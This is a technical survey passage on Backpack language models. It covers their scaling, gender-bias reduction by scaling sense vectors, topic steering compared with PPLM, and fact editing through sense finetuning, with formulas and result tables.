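### How far anyone has scaled a Backpack

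The largest known Backpack trained from scratch has 1.4 billion parameters. Its training ran for 450,000 steps on OpenWebText and took about 8.6 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, according to the *Model Card for Levanter-Backpack-1.4B* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The center released the model in June 2023 together with its training software, which Hall, Zhou and Liang (2023) describe in *Levanter*.

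The model shows that training at this size is possible, but its card gives little evidence of how well it works, with a training loss curve and no benchmark scores. The center's Levanter release notes also list a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 trained on OpenWebText, which would be a natural comparison, but they don't compare the two.

Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026) trained the next largest Backpacks in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*. These English models have trunks modelled on the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, and the paper lists their sizes as 124, 345 and 762 million parameters. Those figures appear to be for the trunks alone, in which case the largest complete model has nearly 900 million.

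Cruz and colleagues adapted Backpacks of different sizes to Indonesian and Swahili. The largest model's average accuracy on three reasoning and reading tests was about 2.2 percentage points higher than the smallest model's. Perplexity fell from 10.6 to 8.2 in Indonesian but only from 11.8 to 11.5 in Swahili. Backpacks therefore improve with size over this range, but Cruz and colleagues didn't train Transformers of the same sizes in the same way, so their results can't show whether Backpacks improve as fast as Transformers do.

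Direct comparisons with a Transformer therefore stop at 350 million parameters, and the trends below that size conflict. In the 2023 results, the Backpack does worse relative to the Transformer as the trunk grows. In the 2026 results, its relative gap to a Transformer of equal size narrows slightly as the models grow, but the models compared were trained on different text.

If Backpacks trail Transformers because they have fewer blocks, the gap should be smaller in very large models. With 16 senses, the sense network has about as many parameters as six Transformer blocks at any model width, because both grow with the square of the width. Giving up six blocks removes 43% of a 14-block model's depth, but only 6% of a 96-block model's. The results so far support this explanation only weakly. Between 70 and 350 million parameters, the share of blocks lost fell from 43% to 25%, while the differential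 Backpack's perplexity went from 12% to 11% above the Transformer's. A large model might also need more than 16 senses, which would make the sense network bigger, and any loss of accuracy from the weighted sum itself could grow as the trunk becomes more capable.

None of this is enough to predict how a Backpack with many billions of parameters would compare with a Transformer, in perplexity or on harder tasks such as following instructions and writing code. It is also unknown whether training would remain stable, since Sun and Hewitt already had problems with stability in their small Chinese models. Someone would have to train both kinds of model from scratch at that scale to find out. Converting an existing Transformer has not been a workable alternative so far. When Cruz and Aji (2026) tried it on a 360-million-parameter model in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, its perplexity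 rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357.

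## Reducing gender bias by scaling down a sense

Several groups have edited a Backpack's sense vectors to reduce gender bias. They find the sense vector of a profession noun that contributes most to the difference between the model's predictions of "he" and "she", and multiply it by a number below one wherever the noun appears.

### Finding and scaling the sense

For sense $\ell$ of a noun $x$, the difference between the scores of the two pronouns is

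$$g_\ell(x) = (E_{\text{he}} - E_{\text{she}})\cdot C(x)_\ell$$

The sense to edit is the one for which this number is furthest from zero, in either direction. If the engineer multiplies its vector by $\delta$, the log odds of the pronouns in a given sentence become

$$\log\frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})} = \delta\,\alpha\, g + r$$

Here $\alpha$ is the sense weight the trunk gives this sense of the noun, and $r$ is the combined effect of the noun's other senses and all the other words. In the "my nurse" example, $r$ was zero, so removing the sense made the pronouns equally likely.

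In real sentences $r$ is rarely zero. Suppose $\alpha g$ is 1.5. If $r$ is 0.5, removing the sense lowers the log odds from 2 to 0.5, and some bias towards "he" remains. If $r$ is −0.5, removing it lowers the log odds from 1 to −0.5, and "she" becomes more likely than "he". Both $\alpha$ and $r$ change with the context, so no fixed $\delta$ can make the two pronouns equally likely in every sentence.

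Hewitt and colleagues didn't search for the sense with a formula. They read through the sense vectors of their 170-million-parameter Backpack and noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns held gendered pronouns. These are some of its most extreme scores for two nouns:

| Noun | Tokens that sense 10 raises | Tokens that sense 10 lowers |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | professional (+12.2), She (+11.6) | himself (−13.4), His (−13.2), his (−12.6), he (−11.4) |
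| developer | none among the listed tokens | She (−15.3), herself (−15.1), her (−13.0), corruption (−12.3), she (−12.2), gam (−12.1), HR (−12.1) |

In both cases the stereotype works largely by making the other gender's pronouns less likely. The scores are so large because they haven't yet been multiplied by the sense weight. With a weight of 0.1, sense 10 of "nurse" would lower the logit of "he" by 1.1, which cuts its odds relative to an unaffected token to about a third. The sense also includes words with no obvious connection to gender, such as "corruption" for "developer", and scaling the vector down weakens their effect too.

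### The experiment of 2023

Hewitt and colleagues took 40 profession nouns from WinoBias, a 2018 dataset for testing gender bias in how models resolve pronouns. They put each noun into 13 sentence openings, such as "My nurse said that" and "The nurse was with the car. When". For each of the 520 combinations, they divided the probability of the likelier pronoun by that of the other, and averaged the results:

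$$\text{bias} = \text{mean}\left[\max\left(\frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})},\; \frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})}\right)\right]$$

A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability in every sentence would have a bias of 1. Because the larger probability is always the numerator, a model that switches from favouring "he" to favouring "she" in a sentence still counts as biased there.

The paper tests two versions of the edit. One removes sense 10 of the noun entirely. The other removes only a fraction of it, fitted separately for each profession on five openings not used in the evaluation, such as "The nurse came into the room. When". The comparison is a Transformer with the "he" minus "she" direction removed from the noun's embedding, again either completely or by a fitted fraction.

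| Model and edit | Mean pronoun ratio | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unedited | 7.02 | – |
| Transformer, direction removed | 6.72 | 5% |
| Transformer, fitted fraction | 7.02 | 0% |
| Backpack, unedited | 4.34 | – |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 | 44% |
| Backpack, fitted fraction | 2.16 | 65% |

The percentages are reductions in the ratio's excess over 1, which is the part that counts as bias. Removing sense 10 lowers that excess by 44%, from 3.34 to 1.88. The ratio itself falls by 34% when sense 10 is removed and by 50% with fitted fractions.

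Using fitted fractions reduced bias much more than complete removal did, so complete removal must have been the wrong amount for at least some professions. It most likely overshot, as in the example with $r = -0.5$. Even with fitted fractions, the more likely pronoun was on average about twice as probable as the other. Part of the remaining bias comes from the noun's other senses and from the rest of the sentence, which the edit doesn't change.

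One sentence with odds of 20 to 1 adds as much to the average as ten sentences with odds of 2 to 1, so a large drop in the average could come mainly from reducing the odds for a few professions where they were very uneven.

The comparison with the Transformer is less informative than it looks in the table. The Backpack started out less biased, and Hewitt and colleagues say they have no strong hypothesis why, so the difference might not recur with another pair of models. The researchers also knew much more when editing the Backpack, because they had inspected its trained vectors but only guessed at a gender direction in the Transformer.

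One result does favour the Backpack: the fractions fitted on five openings also reduced bias on the 13 test openings, whereas in the Transformer they brought no improvement. This may be because an edit to a Transformer's embedding has different effects in different sentences, but a badly chosen direction would also explain it.

The setting is also narrow, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. Each sentence contains one profession and no other clue to the person's gender, and the test measures only the prediction of the next token. Some of the openings are garbled ("A nurse went to chat over to chat before"), and the list of nouns includes "construction", presumably left over from "construction worker". Hewitt and colleagues also found that the edit slightly raised the probability of "they" relative to "he" and "she", which the bias measure does not capture.

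Finding the sense by eye would be tedious in a new model, because any sense index can hold the gender content. Later work automated this step or avoided it. Sun and Hewitt adapted the procedure to Chinese characters, and the 2024 work on model editing finetuned sense vectors on example biased sentences instead of scaling them.

### Halving, removing and reversing a sense

Skianis and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on 20 profession nouns and six sentence templates. They used the formula for $g$ to pick the most gendered sense of each noun, then changed that sense's weights while the model ran. They tried halving the weights, setting them to zero, and making them all negative by replacing each weight $A$ with $-|A|$. They call the third method suppression.

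In a softmax Backpack, suppression is the same as multiplying the sense vector by −1, because all the weights are positive. In a differential Backpack, weights can also be negative, and suppression reverses only the positive ones. No fixed multiplier has this effect, so an engineer can't store the edit as a changed vector and has to apply it while the model runs.

Skianis and colleagues measured bias as the mean absolute difference between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she", so 0 means no bias. An edit can reduce this difference just by damaging the model, since a model that gave every token the same probability would score 0. They therefore also measured how much the edit changed the other predictions. They set aside the gendered words, rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions with and without the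 edit, which is zero if the two are identical. The table gives the KL divergence in brackets.

| Backpack | Unedited | Halved | Removed | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 70 million | 1.14 | 1.06 (0.002) | 0.98 (0.007) | 0.86 (0.030) |
| Differential, 70 million | 1.77 | 1.65 (0.006) | 1.58 (0.024) | 1.47 (0.095) |
| Softmax, 170 million | 1.74 | 1.42 (0.015) | 1.20 (0.052) | 1.19 (0.173) |
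| Differential, 170 million | 1.92 | 1.62 (0.004) | 1.38 (0.015) | 1.16 (0.056) |
| Softmax, 350 million | 1.29 | 1.08 (0.009) | 0.96 (0.037) | 0.93 (0.233) |
| Differential, 350 million | 1.49 | 1.29 (0.003) | 1.16 (0.011) | 1.01 (0.042) |

Every edit reduced bias in every model, and stronger edits reduced it more. At 170 million parameters, suppressing the sense cut bias by 39.7% in the differential Backpack and 31.4% in the softmax one, and the differential model's other predictions changed about a third as much. At 350 million, suppression cut bias by 32.5% and 27.7%, and the differential model's other predictions changed less than a fifth as much. In the softmax models of these two sizes, reversing the sense reduced bias only slightly more than removing it did, and changed other predictions much more. Skianis and colleagues conclude that the differential Backpack is easier to control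 from 170 million parameters upwards. At 70 million, the softmax model lost more bias and its other predictions changed less, which they can't explain.

The case for the differential model depends on measuring how much bias falls rather than how much remains. The differential Backpacks start out more biased at all three sizes, so their bias has more room to fall. At 170 million parameters, suppressing the sense in the differential model leaves a bias of 1.16 at a KL divergence of 0.056, practically the same as removing the sense in the softmax model (1.20 at 0.052). At 350 million, removal in the softmax model gives both lower bias and less collateral change (0.96 at 0.037) than suppression in the differential model (1.01 at 0.042). Signed weights therefore offer no clear benefit to someone who just wants a less biased model. With one edited model of each type at each size, small differences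 in either direction could also be due to chance in training.

The 2026 percentages can't be compared with the 44% and 65% of 2023 because the measures differ. If the odds in every sentence fell from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, the reduction would be 67% on the 2023 measure and 50% on the 2026 measure. On the 2026 measure, a bias of 1.92 corresponds to typical odds of about 6.8 to 1, and a bias of 1.16 to about 3.2 to 1.

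Perplexity on held-out text changed by less than 0.004 in all these tests. A small change is expected, since the edits affect one sense of each of 20 nouns and most passages contain none of those nouns. The KL divergence is a better guide to side effects because it is measured on sentences where the edit is active.

### From pronouns to search results

Gender bias can also affect which documents a search engine puts first. *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* (Rekabsaz and Schedl, 2020) compared BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, with six neural rankers. On queries that mention no gender, all seven favoured passages with male words, and the neural rankers generally did so more than BM25.

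Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025) turned the released Backpack-GPT2 into a passage ranker in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, which appeared at the European Conference on Information Retrieval in 2026. They replaced the output matrix with a small two-layer network that converts the Backpack's summed vector into one number, the estimated relevance of a passage to a query, and sorted passages by this number. They finetuned the model on about 530,000 training queries from MS MARCO, a collection of questions from Bing's search logs with passages that people have marked as relevant.

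To find the gendered senses, they took word pairs such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman" and computed the cosine similarity between the two words' vectors for each sense index. They averaged the similarities over all the pairs and chose the two indices with the lowest averages, reasoning that a sense that separates the genders should point in different directions for the two words. They then multiplied those two senses by a factor $\lambda$ for every token, with no further training.

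This edit is much less precise than the one for profession nouns. A sense index has only a loosely consistent role across the vocabulary, so scaling it down for every word also weakens much that is unrelated to gender. A low average similarity may not even indicate gender, because some indices could have dissimilar vectors for most pairs of words. A nonlinear network follows the sum, so the engineer can't calculate in advance how halving a sense will change the relevance score.

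The bias measures come from Rekabsaz and Schedl. The simpler version gives a passage a male score of 1 if it contains any word from a list such as "he", "man" and "him", and 0 otherwise, with a female score defined in the same way. A second version adds up the logarithms of the word counts, so a word that occurs once adds nothing. Rank Bias (RaB) is the average male score minus the average female score over the top $t$ passages, averaged over all queries:

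$$\text{RaB}_t = \text{mean over queries}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(\text{male}(d_i) - \text{female}(d_i)\big)\right]$$

Positive values mean that the results lean male. Afzali and colleagues write the subtraction in the opposite order, but their values for BM25 and the older neural rankers are positive, as they were in 2020, so they probably computed it in the original order. A companion measure, Average Rank Bias, gives more weight to passages near the top.

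For relevance, they used mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and 0 if it isn't in the top ten. They also used NDCG, which gives more credit to relevant passages the higher they appear. The rankers reordered the 100 passages that BM25 had found for each query. All values are for the top ten results:

| Ranker | MRR | NDCG | Rank Bias, any gendered word | Rank Bias, word counts |
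|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.194 | 0.241 | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| ConvKNRM, an older neural ranker | 0.277 | 0.332 | 0.064 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 of similar size | 0.316 | 0.384 | not given | not given |
| Backpack, unedited | 0.334 | 0.402 | 0.047 | 0.064 |
| Backpack, two senses halved | 0.325 | 0.395 | 0.039 | 0.053 |

Halving the two senses lowered Rank Bias by 17% on both versions of the measure, and lowered MRR by about 3% and NDCG by about 2%. The edited Backpack also had the lowest bias of all the rankers tested at cut-offs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 passages. However, much of its lead over the older neural rankers existed before the edit, since the unedited Backpack was already about as biased as BM25. Without a bias figure for the GPT-2 ranker, we cannot tell whether the Backpack design contributed to this low starting bias. Halving two senses unrelated to gender would also be a useful control,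 because any disturbance of the ranking might change the mix of passages.

Rekabsaz and Schedl note that the measure averages over queries without regard to how the values are spread, so strongly male and strongly female results cancel out. This matters for their 1,765 test queries because they first picked the queries whose results leaned furthest in either direction, then had crowd workers identify those that mention no gender. A ranker could score near zero on this set while giving very lopsided results for most of the queries.

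Ordinary retrieval models may allow targeted edits as well. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) traced gender sensitivity from the input embeddings to a small set of attention heads in the late layers. These heads also help match query terms to document terms, so switching them off would probably make the search results less relevant.

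### What pronoun odds say about fairness

If the model gives "he" and "she" equal odds after "CEO", it has lost one particular association in the sentences tested. Skianis and colleagues point out that their measure leaves out non-binary people, languages other than English and biases that don't involve pronouns. Multiplying the sense by a factor above one would instead strengthen a stereotype.

Even for pronouns, the measured bias can depend on how the test is worded. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six language models descriptions of people, such as someone with long hair, and varied whether the prompt mentioned gender or contained an instruction. This changed the preferred pronoun in roughly half of the cases, usually towards "they" and away from "he". Small changes to prompts from earlier studies also often shifted the measured bias or reversed it.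 A reduction measured on six templates or 13 openings could therefore be quite different on another set, although the sense edit applies to every sentence that contains the noun.

Pronoun odds are also a poor predictor of gender bias in longer text. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, scored nine models on next-word gender associations for the 40 WinoBias occupations. They also asked the models to write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for learners of English, all about people in those occupations. The next-word scores had no significant correlation with gender bias in the longer texts. Choosing the model with the best score was no better than chance at identifying the one that produced the least biased long texts, and bias in one kind of text mostly did not predict bias in another.

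Decisions about people also need a separate test. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models choose between job candidates in 177 occupations. Every model with instruction training favoured women over otherwise identical men. On average, these models selected women 13% more often and disabled candidates 6% less often. Models without that training showed only small effects. A model could therefore give "he" a higher probability than "she" when referring to a CEO and still select women more often for the job. Equalizing the pronoun probabilities might then leave its hiring decisions unchanged or tilt them further towards women. Nobody has run such a test on a Backpack, and none of the Backpacks in the debiasing experiments had the instruction training that produced most of the effect.

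## Steering topics and editing facts through sense vectors

Multiplying a sense vector by a number below one weakens an association, and a number above one strengthens it. In 2023, Hewitt and colleagues scaled up sense vectors to make a Backpack generate text about a chosen topic, and swapped one association for another by hand. A year later they used training to find the edits, and measured how well this corrected facts, stereotypes and grammar.

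### Boosting the senses that fit a topic

The user describes a topic with a few words, such as "arts" and "culture". For every sense vector in the vocabulary, the program adds up the scores it gives to these words and divides by the highest score it gives to any token:

$$s\big(C(x)_\ell\big) = \frac{\sum_{w \in \text{topic}} E_w \cdot C(x)_\ell}{\max_v \, E_v \cdot C(x)_\ell}$$

Dividing by the top token's score keeps sense vectors whose scores are all large from crowding out the others. A sense that scores "sports" at 8 and its top token at 10 gets 0.8, while one that scores "sports" at 8 and its top token at 40 gets 0.2.

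The program then ranks all 804,112 sense vectors and assigns each a factor $\delta$ according to its rank. Hewitt and colleagues used three strengths:

| Strength | Top 20% of senses | Next 20% | Remaining 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 3 | 1 |

On average, three of a token's 16 senses are in the top group and three more in the next, so many of the boosted senses must have only a loose connection to the topic. As the model writes, each factor multiplies the sense weight that the trunk has computed:

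$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\,\delta_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

Boosting a sense vector has an effect only if its token is already in the text. The text may start with no sports words, so the method first depends on senses that are weakly related to sport. Boosting these makes a sports word slightly more likely, and once the model has written one, that word's own senses add to the effect.

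This could easily run away, so the program fades each boost as the text comes to express what the sense encodes. It adds up the positive scores that the sense gives to the tokens written so far, and uses the total $a$ to compute a mixing weight $m$:

$$a = \sum_i \max\big(E_{x_i}\cdot C(x_j)_\ell,\, 0\big), \qquad m = \sigma(6 - f a)\,\frac{1+j}{100}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, $j$ is the token's position in the text, and $f$ is 7.5 divided by the largest factor in use. The factor actually applied is $m\delta + (1-m)$. (The paper prints $a$ instead of $m$ in the last bracket, but describes a mixture of the boost and 1, so this is presumably a slip.)

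The position term favours recent tokens. Around the tenth token, $m$ can't exceed about 0.1, and even the strongest boost of 3.3 shrinks to about 1.2. The other term can switch a boost off abruptly. At strength 3, this term falls to one half when $a$ reaches 2.6, and a single token can add far more than that to $a$, since sense scores can exceed 10. Every token that the sense raises counts towards $a$, even if it is outside the topic, so a boost may also fade before the topic has appeared.

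### The comparison with PPLM

Hewitt and colleagues compared this with Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), a 2019 method for ordinary Transformers by Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues. Before predicting each token, PPLM uses gradients to find small changes to the network's internal vectors that would make the topic words more likely, then applies them. Computing gradients for every token makes PPLM considerably slower than multiplying sense weights.

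The test used 17 topics from a classifier built for tweets and described each topic with the words in its label. The researchers generated 500 samples per topic at each steering strength, and used PPLM to steer their 124-million-parameter Transformer. A sample counted as on topic if the classifier gave the intended topic a probability above one half.

They judged the quality of the text with MAUVE, a measure introduced by Krishna Pillutla and colleagues in 2021. It compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, in this case from OpenWebText. A language model turns each text into a vector, a clustering program sorts the vectors into groups, and MAUVE compares how the two collections are distributed over the groups. It computes the KL divergence of each distribution from mixtures of the two and summarises the results as an area between 0 and 1, where 1 means that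 the distributions match. The score falls if the generated texts are unlike human writing or cover only a small part of its range.

| Model and setting | On topic | Tokens that are topic words | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unsteered | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.95 |
| PPLM, step size 0.04 | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.81 |
| PPLM, step size 0.05 | 30.3% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| PPLM, step size 0.06 | 37.7% | 12.3% | 0.41 |
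| PPLM, step size 0.07 | 40.8% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Backpack, unsteered | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, strength 1 | 12.1% | 0.2% | 0.91 |
| Backpack, strength 2 | 24.3% | 1.5% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strength 3 | 35.3% | 3.5% | 0.83 |

When about 24% of samples were on topic, the Backpack's MAUVE score had fallen by 0.02, compared with 0.14 for the Transformer steered with PPLM. The difference was much larger at the next comparable level, where the Backpack had a MAUVE score of 0.83 with 35.3% of samples on topic, and PPLM had 0.41 with 37.7%. PPLM could raise the on-topic share further, but then almost one token in five was a topic word. The Backpack stayed on topic with far fewer topic words, presumably because boosting a sense also makes related words more likely.

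Even so, nearly two thirds of the Backpack's samples missed the topic at the strongest setting, and the samples that the classifier accepted were not always good. The paper prints the first accepted sample for each topic at strength 2. The fashion sample mentions a "fashion label" and "fashion week", then keeps repeating "fashion", with an occasional "style". The food sample mentions food trucks in its first sentence, then becomes a report of a fatal shooting. PPLM's samples have similar faults, with runs such as "pop pop" and "relationships relationships".

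Chen and Kim identified a flaw in the formula that makes this kind of repetition more likely. The sense weights normally sum to one for each sense, but the boosted weights can sum to much more, which enlarges all the differences between logits. If a sense makes one token four times as likely as another, multiplying its contribution by 2.2 makes it 21 times as likely. As the factor grows, the model eventually puts all its probability on a single token instead of following the boosted sense's whole distribution, as intended. Chen and Kim proposed normalising the boosted weights. The fade should also have limited the repetition, since the senses of "fashion" that raise "fashion" should lose their boost as soon as the word appears. Hewitt and colleagues don't explain why it failed here.

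The comparison is now mostly of historical interest. Instruction-tuned models write about sport when asked, so few people need either method to choose a topic.

### Moving the MacBook from Apple to HP

Boosting or weakening a sense vector only changes the strength of the associations it already contains. To replace one association with another, Hewitt and colleagues changed the direction of the vectors. For example, they edited the sense vectors of "MacBook" so that the word was associated with HP instead of Apple.

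Let $e_r$ be the embedding of the word to remove, "Apple", and $e_a$ that of the word to add, "HP". Let $c$ be one of the sense vectors of "MacBook". It gives "Apple" the score $s = c \cdot e_r$. Subtracting the right multiple of $e_r$ reduces this score to zero:

$$c' = c - \frac{s}{\lVert e_r\rVert^2}\,e_r, \qquad e_r\cdot c' = s - s = 0$$

This is a projection, which removes the part of $c$ that points along $e_r$ and leaves the rest alone. The edit then adds $e_a$ in the same proportion, with a scaling term $\phi$ to allow for the different lengths of the two embeddings:

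$$\tilde c = c + \frac{s}{\lVert e_r\rVert^2}\left(\frac{e_a}{\phi} - e_r\right), \qquad \phi = \frac{\lVert e_a\rVert^2}{\lVert e_r\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $\tilde c$ by each embedding gives the new scores of the two words:

$$e_a\cdot\tilde c = e_a\cdot c + s\left(1 - \frac{e_a\cdot e_r}{\lVert e_r\rVert^2}\right), \qquad e_r\cdot\tilde c = s\,\frac{e_a\cdot e_r}{\lVert e_a\rVert^2}$$

If the embeddings are perpendicular, $e_a \cdot e_r$ is zero and the transfer is exact. A sense that gave "Apple" 6 and "HP" 1 now gives them 0 and 7. But the embeddings of two computer makers are probably similar. If they are equally long and their cosine similarity is 0.3, only 70% of the score moves, and the sense gives "Apple" 1.8 and "HP" 5.2. A sense of "MacBook" unrelated to Apple has $s = 0$ and doesn't change.

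The formula in the preprint divides by the squared length of a sense vector of "Apple", $\lVert C(x_r)_\ell\rVert^2$, but a projection should divide by the squared length of the embedding of "Apple". This is probably a misprint, since Hewitt and colleagues describe the step as a projection. As printed, the formula would move only a quarter of the association if the sense vector were twice as long as the embedding. If the sense vector were half as long, the formula would move four times the right amount, and "Apple" would go from 6 to −18 in the perpendicular case.

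The evidence that the edit works is three samples. In one, the edited Backpack continues a sentence about the MacBook's form factor with HP's "Linux-based computing strategy" and a machine called the Hyper 212. In another, it credits HP with a "15-year flood" of laptops. The third comes from a different edit, which changed the American football player Brady's team from the Patriots to the Colts. The text stays about as fluent as the model's usual output, but Hewitt and colleagues present this only as a proof of concept. They did not count how often the edit succeeds or check what else it changes.

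Some of the edit's limits follow from the algebra. The edit weakens other Apple words, such as "macOS", only to the extent that their embeddings align with that of "Apple", so the model might still describe an HP MacBook as running Apple's software. The edit also works in only one direction, from the MacBook to HP. It changes only the senses of "MacBook", so predictions stay exactly the same for text that mentions HP but not the MacBook. For example, the model is no more likely to include the MacBook in a list of HP's laptops.

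### Learning from one canonical example

The MacBook edit requires a person to choose what to remove and what to add. In their 2024 work on model editing, Hewitt and colleagues needed only a simple statement of a behaviour to encourage or prevent, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", which they call a canonical example. They train the model on one such example per behaviour, then test whether it behaves correctly in more complicated text, such as a paragraph about Mauritius that leads up to the name of its capital.

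The edited model must also stay almost the same everywhere else. Its average prediction error on general web text, the logarithm of its perplexity, may rise by a factor of at most $1+\epsilon$:

$$\frac{\text{error after editing}}{\text{error before editing}} \le 1 + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = 0.001,\ 0.0001 \text{ or } 0.00001$$

For a model with a perplexity of 20.1, the loosest limit allows a rise to about 20.16 and the strictest to 20.1006. *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design* (Hewitt, 2024) justifies such limits by arguing that someone who really understands a complex system should be able to trace a fault to particular components and repair them without harming the rest.

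There are six datasets, each with its own threshold for success:

| Dataset | Training example | Success on a test text |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | "The capital of Romania is Bucuresti" | The capital gets at least 20% probability |
| Chief executives | "The CEO of Renault is Luca de Meo" | The name gets at least 5% |
| Stereotypes | A statement that researchers are "coldhearted", to be made less likely | The stereotyped word gets less than 0.1% |
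| Pronouns | "The nurse said", followed by "she" or "he" | Neither pronoun is more than 1.5 times as likely as the other |
| Verb agreement | "The pilots screen" instead of "The pilots screens" | The correct form is at least 16 times as likely |
| New entities | A paragraph about someone recently famous, such as the singer Phoebe Bridgers | A name from the person's Wikipedia entry gets at least 5% |

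The training sets range from 20 examples for pronouns to 1,053 for stereotypes. GPT-4 and its predecessor wrote many of the test texts.

### Choosing the senses and training them

The method, called sense finetuning, changes only a few sense vectors for each example. To choose them, the program looks at how much weight the trunk gives each sense when predicting the example's target words, and subtracts a multiple of the weight it usually gets in general text:

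$$\text{importance}(c) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{target}} \alpha_{tc} \;-\; \lambda\,\cdot\,\text{average over general texts of} \sum_t \alpha_{tc}$$

In most runs $\lambda$ was 1,000, which heavily penalises senses of common words. The program therefore leaves out the senses of "the", which get a lot of weight in almost any text. For the statement that Yaren is the capital of Nauru, it selected senses of "aur", one of the pieces into which the tokenizer splits "Nauru". Training raised the scores these senses give to "Y" and "aren", the two pieces of "Yaren".

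The program picks 5 to 12 senses per example and trains them together. Ten senses for each of the 119 capitals amount to at most 1,190 of the 804,112 sense vectors. The program learns a separate correction for each chosen vector and keeps the trunk frozen. A training penalty also discourages changes to the model's predictions on ordinary text.

Because the logits are a plain sum, the effect of a training step is easy to derive. When the goal is to make a target token $y$ more likely, the step moves a sense vector $c$ in the direction

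$$\alpha_c\Big(E_y - \sum_w p(w)\,E_w\Big)$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the weight of the sense in the example. The vector moves towards the embedding of the target and away from the average embedding of what the model currently predicts. Word2vec learns its vectors in much the same way.

If training changes a sense vector by $\Delta$, the logit of token $w$ in any other text changes by $\alpha'_c\,(E_w\cdot\Delta)$, where $\alpha'_c$ is the weight of the sense in that text. The weights are never negative in a softmax Backpack, so a correction learned from one short sentence moves each token's logit in the same direction in every text. But the method can't change the weights, so if the trunk gives the edited senses of "Nauru" little weight by the end of a long paragraph, the model will still fail to name Yaren.

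### Results by dataset

Hewitt and colleagues tested sense finetuning on their 170-million-parameter Backpack and compared it with two general methods. Full finetuning trains every parameter of the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a product of two small matrices to some of the model's large matrices and trains only those additions. The researchers made 25 attempts to find good training settings for each method and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives success rates before editing and the improvement in percentage points.

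| Dataset | Before | Full, strictest limit | LoRA, strictest | Senses, strictest | Full, loosest limit | Senses, loosest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 9.9% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Chief executives | 3.1% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Stereotypes | 76.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| Pronouns | 9.2% | −0.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 13.9 |
| Verb agreement | 56.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 16.4 |
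| New entities | 23.0% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 29.6% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 8.6 |

Under the strictest limit, sense finetuning improved the average success rate by 4.8 points, compared with 0.3 points for full finetuning, the next best method. Nearly four fifths of that gain came from pronouns and verb agreement. The method did much less for facts. It raised the success rate for capitals from 9.9% to 12.5%, and its lead over full finetuning there could be due to chance. None of the methods taught the model much about new entities.

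One reason may be the length of the test texts. The pronoun and verb tests average about 10 tokens, roughly twice the length of their training examples. The paragraphs about capitals average 110 tokens, compared with 10 for the training statements, so the trunk has many more tokens to spread its weight over. It is also easier to teach the model to choose between "he" and "she" than to teach it a name it has hardly seen. The experiments don't test these explanations separately.

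The advantage also depends on how much the model is allowed to change. When the limit is looser, full finetuning catches up on verb agreement and does slightly better on chief executives. Sense finetuning is more precise, largely because of the architecture. Sense finetuning does not change the predictions for a text that contains none of the edited tokens, whereas full finetuning changes the predictions for every text at least slightly.

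Hewitt and colleagues also tested MEMIT, a 2022 method for editing facts in Transformers. It calculates how the network's internal vector for a subject such as "Romania" would have to change to produce the right answer, then adjusts feed-forward layers to make that change. On Pythia, an open Transformer with 6.9 billion parameters, MEMIT gained only 2.7 points for capitals under the middle limit when given the same plain sentences as the other methods. When the researchers marked which words were the subject, it gained 21.0 points for capitals, 21.8 for chief executives and 32.2 for pronouns. Under that limit, sense finetuning gained 4.3, 0.6 and 11.7 points on the Backpack. Pythia is about 40 times the size of the Backpack, so the comparison isn't fair, but it gives no reason to think that editing facts requires an architecture with sense vectors. MEMIT did little for stereotypes or verb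 agreement, even with the subject marked.

### Damage close to the edit

A limit on average error is easy to meet for a method that changes only rare tokens. If an edit ruined every sentence about Nauru, the average over general web text would barely move. The researchers therefore wrote further tests for over-generalisation, with texts close to the edit where the model should not apply it:

- For capitals, the text leads up to another city in the same country, such as Kyoto for Japan.
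- For chief executives, it asks for the head of a company that wasn't in the training examples.
- For stereotypes, the model has to predict a dictionary definition of the group.
- For pronouns, the text has already used a pronoun for the person, and the model should use the same one again.
- For verb agreement, the subjects and verbs from training appear in ordinary sentences.
- For new entities, it asks about subjects whose facts haven't changed recently.

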